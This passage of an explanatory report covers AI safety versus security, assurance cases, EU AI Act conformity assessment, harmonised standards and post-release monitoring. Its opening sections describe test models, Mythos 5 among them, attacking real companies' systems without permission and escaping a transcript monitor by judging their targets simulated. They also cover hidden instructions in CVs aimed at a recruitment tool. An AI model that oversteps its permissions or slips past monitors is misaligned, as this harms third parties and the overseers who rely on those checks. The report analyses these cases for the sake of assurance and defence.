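| Who acted | The model | People with accounts, through the model | The applicant |
| What permission they had | None from PyPI or the security company | To use Claude lawfully, and none from the targets | To choose a layout and state true facts |
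| Which control failed | Network isolation, monitoring and the model's training | Refusals and checks on accounts | Text extraction |
| Who must be told | PyPI, the companies affected and the test contractor | The targets and the authorities | Employers that use the tool |
| Result | Safety failure for Anthropic, security failure for the companies | Both | Safety failure, with the urgency of an attack |

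Applying the third question to the first case shows that Mythos 5 lacked permission, even though Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where to look. Anthropic could not have given it permission to enter another company's systems. Opus 4.7 made the same mistake when it assumed that a real company was part of the exercise because it could reach that company.

The fourth question is often the most useful. Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A flaw in the model's reasoning had weakened a control meant to contain the model, so alignment and security staff would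 have had to fix the problem together.

Newer monitors that Anthropic built to block attempts to leave a test environment caught the behaviour reliably. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models' rate is still too high to rely on training alone, although the models may have noticed that the repeat was a simulation.

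The two-column case is the most debatable. The applicant broke no rule, and the provider could hardly punish someone for choosing a layout, though an employer may feel cheated and want to call it an attack. Calling it a safety failure correctly directs the repair to the text extraction. The provider should still treat it as urgent, because other applicants may copy the layout. If the employer published a rule requiring single-column CVs, the third answer would change, and so would the result.

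The procedure works badly when nobody has written down the purpose or the permissions, which is why Microsoft's Tay would still be a hard case.

### Separate teams and separate rules

Aviation has long kept safety and security apart, with one set of specialists handling aircraft standards and operating procedures and another handling passenger screening and cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues point out that the two fields rely on different expertise, resources and people. Separation also gives each field its own budget, which protects the one that interests managers less. A team that thinks only about determined attackers may reject a cheap measure because an expert could get round it, even if it would prevent many accidents.

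For example, a label on AI-generated text helps readers identify it, but a forger can remove the label by rewording the text. A safety team would probably keep the label because it informs readers, while a security team might call it broken because a forger can remove it. Each team would be right about the question it is responsible for, which is a reason to have both.

Lin and colleagues favour joint teams and a single framework for managing risk, because safety flaws can cause security flaws and vice versa. The test incidents support this view. A security review could have found the open connection, and an alignment test could have found the recklessness, but Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Designing such a test requires knowledge of both safety and security. Even the nuclear industry,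 which has kept the two apart in its treaties, may be bringing them closer together. Qi and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has suggested that its safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

The evidence for either arrangement consists mostly of examples, and nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of companies with joint and separate teams. Keeping the tests separate but sharing the incident log makes sense for a small provider, such as the maker of the recruitment tool, because a wrong label doesn't show what caused it.

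Governments face the same choice when they name their institutions. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said its work would not change.

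Critics thought it would. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, thought ethics was being downgraded. Others read the name as a signal to the US government, because it came days after the US vice-president, JD Vance, had played down AI safety in a speech in Paris.

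Kyle's claim has held up fairly well for one part of safety. The institute still tests whether models do what their developers intend, as in its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks. No outsider had hijacked the model, so by most definitions this work is safety research, even though the institute has "security" in its name.

The critics' point about bias is harder to answer. An evaluator with the institute's new priorities would have good reason to study hidden instructions in CVs, but less reason to check whether a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another. In Britain, that task falls largely to other bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024.

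## Documenting the evidence, having it judged and keeping it current

The recruitment tool's file may contain an accuracy test, an attack test and several hundred pages of logs, but no explanation of why an employer should rely on the tool. An *assurance case* provides one through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a given use. Britain began to require assurance cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers also write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft.

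### What goes into the case

A case starts with a *claim* specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "at least 90% of labels are right". The *evidence* is whatever someone measured or inspected, and the *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The *assumptions* are the things the argument depends on that nobody has fully checked. *Counter-evidence* is any result that weighs against the claim, and authors are tempted to leave it out.

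A safety case can look complete and still miss the main danger. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An author who already believes a system is safe will mostly collect evidence that it is. A second person should therefore look for flaws in each argument and record what they find.

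### A short case for the recruitment tool

Suppose the provider repairs the text extraction and reruns its tests on version 3 of the tool. The provider's main claim is that version 3 performs as intended and resists compromise when trained recruiters use it to sort English-language CVs for office jobs. The table divides this claim into five smaller ones, with invented results.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Counter-evidence |
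|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 90% of labels are right | The whole confidence interval lies above 90% | 92% of 2,000 new CVs, with an interval of 90.8% to 93.2% | Future applicants will resemble those in the test | One group had only 100 applicants, too few to show 90% |
| 2. A new layout costs at most 2 points of accuracy | Both versions of each CV contain the same facts | A loss of 0.4 points in 2,000 pairs, with an interval of −0.2 to 1.0 | The test included the layouts that applicants use | 42 applicants got a different label |
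| 3. Hidden instructions work less than 2% of the time | Testers who knew the design found no better attack in ten days | 3 successes on 500 CVs | Applicants won't find a much better attack | The testers found a new kind of attack on day nine |
| 4. One applicant's text cannot expose or change another's application | Permissions set the limits, however the model behaves | A hostile program in the model's place reached nothing else | The live permissions match the tested ones | An engineer once widened them for a demonstration |
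| 5. The tool in use is the tool that the provider tested | The other results apply only to that version | Version records and a nightly rerun of 500 CVs | The rerun would reveal any important change | The supplier's terms allow updates without notice |

The first two claims cover performing as intended, the next two cover resisting compromise, and the fifth supports both.

The assumption in the third claim is the weakest part of the argument. Two testers were still finding new kinds of attack on the ninth of their ten days, and thousands of applicants will have months to try. An assessor who knows that the supplier often changes its models might consider the fifth claim weaker, but the provider can fix that one more easily.

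The main claim is true only if all five smaller claims are, so an assessor can't be more confident in it than in the weakest of them. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of four claims and 60% sure of the third. If the doubts are independent, the assessor should be 0.95⁴ × 0.6 = 49% sure of all five. If they aren't, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Testing another 10,000 ordinary CVs could at best make the assessor certain of the first claim, which would raise the 49% to 51%. The provider would do better to redesign the tool so that an ordinary program chooses the label from facts in the visible text.

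### Who judges the case

The provider assesses its own system first. It can see everything and delay a release, but a delay loses it sales. A *notified body* is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. It can refuse a certificate, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees. A state institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, doesn't depend on sales, but it concentrates on the most capable models and doesn't certify CV filters. An outside evaluator such as METR can publish an opinion, but it sees only what the company agrees to show it and cannot stop a release.

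The EU AI Act calls its formal procedure a *conformity assessment*. The route depends on the kind of system.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | When the provider needs an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | The provider | Never under the AI Act |
| Biometric system, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body | When it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications |
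| Regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | When the product's law requires one |

The provider of the recruitment tool checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, registers the tool and keeps the file for ten years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the 2026 amendment simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies, but a shorter file still has to support the same claims.

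There is a good practical case for self-assessment. A provider can test a repair within days, while an outside body might need weeks just to understand the tool. National systems for outside assessment are also behind schedule, and the European Union gave this as one reason for amending the Act.

Outside assessors can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The auditors examined the company's procedures, and the company hid the silicone from them.

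The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider chooses the threshold, designs the test and judges the result. US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional inquiry criticised the conflicts of interest in that arrangement. The objection is especially strong for the recruitment tool, because the people it wrongly rejects can't see the file and may never learn that the tool made a mistake. An authority can demand the file, but will probably do so only after something has gone wrong.

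A provider could get much of the benefit of independence by paying an outsider to select the final test CVs and run the attack test. The law doesn't require this, but an employer can ask for it before buying.

### What a harmonised standard would add

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). In practice, this *presumption of conformity* shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the tool breaks the law despite following the standard. Without a standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that 90% accuracy is appropriate.

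Publication alone doesn't create the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July, cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for public enquiry in May |
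| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for public enquiry in May, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project registered in August, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered in August, no draft listed |

EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard. The standard covers how a company organises its work, such as who approves a release and how staff handle complaints, so an assessor can confirm that a provider follows it without learning how often the provider's tool is right.

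The legal effect of EN 18286 is also debatable, because the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. Either way, following the standard creates no presumption that a tool is accurate, robust or secure enough for Article 15.

The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity are further along than the accuracy and robustness projects. iTeh's catalogue page, *prEN 18282*, lists 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard. The Commission would still have to review and cite it.

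### How accuracy and robustness fell behind

The European standards bodies originally planned a single document, prEN 18229, for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists all five topics. By November 2025, they had split the document into two parts, the second covering accuracy and robustness, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Serbian standards institute, ISS, records that a comment period on the second part closed on 6 January 2026.

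The plan then changed again. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, but none for accuracy or robustness. Those two topics returned on 4 August as parts 4 and 5. The catalogue of the German institute DIN still lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the abstract covers only transparency, so a provider that orders the draft by its title will probably buy the wrong document.

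CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published a reason for the split, and according to ETUC's newsletter, confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing projects. The most likely reason is the schedule. The Commission requested the five topics as separate items, and Article 40 allows it to cite parts of a standard, so the three easier topics no longer have to wait for the other two. Accuracy and robustness may also have been harder to specify for every sector at once. Both explanations are inferred from the sequence of events.

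Little progress has been visible since August, and DIN lists no draft for either part. EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining steps might take. Its working group agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, and it took effect as a harmonised standard exactly a year later. At that pace, the drafters would have needed agreed texts on accuracy and robustness by 2 December 2026 to finish before Article 15 applies to recruitment tools.

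The delay affects biometric systems more. If the standards are still missing when the duties begin, providers of high-risk biometric systems won't be able to assess themselves unless the Commission fills the gap by adopting *common specifications*, its own technical requirements. In an inquiry into AI standards, staff of the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked whether the Commission would use such specifications to replace deficient standards.

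### The skipped vote, paywalls and representation

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote by the national standards bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that their delayed AI standards could skip the vote if the enquiry result was positive. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. CEN and CENELEC also asked for a small group of experts already active in the work to finish the six most delayed drafts.

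Skipping the formal vote could save several months. EN 18286 still had one, which closed on 11 June after the enquiry closed in January 2026, according to the CEN and CENELEC record. If the bodies skip the vote, they deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. For example, if someone points out that the cybersecurity draft defines adversarial examples too narrowly, the bodies could publish the narrow definition anyway, and providers might build their tests around it for years. According to ETUC's newsletter, some experts on the committee objected to the measures, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan to take account of their concerns.

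Critics also object to paying for rules that have legal effects. A provider has to buy EN 18286, and so does a rejected applicant who wants to check whether the provider followed it. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists "unjustifiable costs" among the problems with AI standards and discusses the Malamud case, in which Carl Malamud's organisation, Public.Resource.Org, sought free access to several standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the requested standards. Standards bodies reply that sales help pay for drafting, but public funding could cover that cost instead.

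Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, has criticised the make-up of the AI standards committee. In January 2025, it reported that more than half of the members came from companies and consultancies. Its later complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC answer that this committee has attracted the widest participation in European AI standardisation so far. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But a seat on the committee is worth less to a group that can't afford to send an expert to every meeting, and a large company can more easily pay someone to attend.

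In April, the Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked the Commission whether it had the legal power to demand more openness from the standards bodies. Her decision of 25 November, which closed the inquiry, found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps. But she still called for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed a new law to replace the current Standardisation Regulation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

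### An assessor who accepted the conclusion but not the reasons

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why an assessor should judge the argument as well as the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe, and sets out eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they could not do serious harm unnoticed. The third is that severe misalignment affecting the models' behaviour in general is very unlikely to have escaped detection. Other claims cover safeguards that would limit the harm if the models were misaligned. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

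Jurkovic and colleagues at METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

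Both reasons support the same conclusion today, but an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model, while good evidence of alignment or of strong safeguards might partly carry over to the next one. A reader who remembers only that METR agreed could wrongly assume that the conclusion also applies to the next model.

METR's doubt about detection is serious because a test that dangerous systems usually pass provides little evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that the tests pass 99% of the harmless ones and 90% of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is:

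(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 9.2%

The pass therefore lowers the probability of danger by less than one percentage point.

METR's review was fairly lightweight, and METR could question the reasoning but could not check much of the underlying data. Evaluators had much more access in two further assessments in November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

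Greater access came with more secrecy in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was withheld, but they have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

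### Monitoring and reporting after release

A conformity assessment covers the tool at one point in time, so the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use. The recruitment tool's provider could have people read a random sample of 400 applications a month without seeing the labels. The sample has to include rejected applications.

The provider also needs a rule for when to investigate, such as whenever fewer than 358 of the 400 labels are right. Under that rule, a tool that is still 92% accurate will cause a false alarm about once every three years. If a newly popular layout has cut accuracy to 86.8%, the provider has a more than 90% chance of detecting the drop in the first month. At five minutes per CV, the check takes about 33 hours a month.

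Some failures also have to go to the authorities, and the deadlines depend on which law applies.

| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Provider to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Manufacturer to the national cyber incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report within 14 days after a fix is available |
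| Severe security incident affecting a product | The same | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| Breach of applicants' personal data | Employer to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, even if no one is physically injured. The definition could therefore cover a hiring tool that rejects qualified women because of gaps for parental leave. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. It should save a full copy of the tool and its logs before repairing anything. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, so the contract should name someone to receive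 the message.

The second and third rows come from the Cyber Resilience Act. As adopted, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, well before its other main obligations. The Act's first supporting standard appeared only on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. If the recruitment tool is a product under the Act and an applicant successfully uses white text against it, the provider could have to report this within 24 hours of having reliable evidence of a malicious exploit. If the hidden text also exposed other people's CVs, the employer would have its own 72-hour deadline, so the provider would have to alert the employer quickly.

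### Which changes need a new assessment

The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is either a change to the intended purpose or a change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements and that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment. Extending the tool to warehouse jobs would change its purpose, and replacing the language model would very probably affect compliance. Replacing a server with an identical one wouldn't change the purpose and shouldn't affect compliance.

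A provider can avoid some new assessments by describing planned changes in the original file. For example, the file could state that the provider will replace the model with its successor only if the successor passes the same accuracy, layout and attack tests on fresh CVs. This seems a fair use of the rule as long as the plan describes the change and its limits. An authority should reject a sentence such as "the provider may change any component", because it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

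### When the supplier changes the model without notice

If the supplier replaces the rented model but keeps its name, the fifth claim in the assurance case becomes false. The old test results, though still true of the old model, then no longer support any claim about the model's behaviour in the tool that employers are using.

The provider can calculate how much accuracy could have changed, without working out the correct labels, by comparing the old and new labels on the same CVs. The tool has only two labels, so each label that changes either corrects an error or creates one. If 3% of the labels change, accuracy on those CVs can move by at most three points, from 92% to somewhere between 89% and 95%. But the lower end of the original interval was only 0.8 points above the 90% target, so even a change in 1% of the labels could leave the claim of 90% accuracy unsupported.

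The nightly rerun of 500 CVs is meant to catch such updates. If the new model changes 1% of labels, the chance that at least one of the 500 changes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If it changes 0.1%, the chance is 39%. The provider first has to measure how often labels change between runs of the same model, or it will mistake ordinary variation for an update. Frequent checks also reduce the number of applications to review after a bad update. At 5,000 applications a year, a nightly check leaves about 14, while a quarterly one leaves about 1,250.

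A contract can prevent much of this by naming a dated version of the model and requiring notice before any change. But the supplier will eventually retire that version, and it may change a filter around the model without changing the model itself, so the provider also needs the nightly check.

Comparing the two models' labels on ordinary CVs doesn't help with the third claim, on hidden instructions. The testers tuned their best attack against the old model. Even if the new model labels every ordinary CV the same way, it might resist that attack but follow an instruction that the testers discarded on the second day. The provider therefore has to repeat the attack test, starting with the attempts that failed against the old model. The fourth claim needs much less work. Its evidence never depended on how the model behaves, so the provider only has to confirm that the permissions haven't changed.
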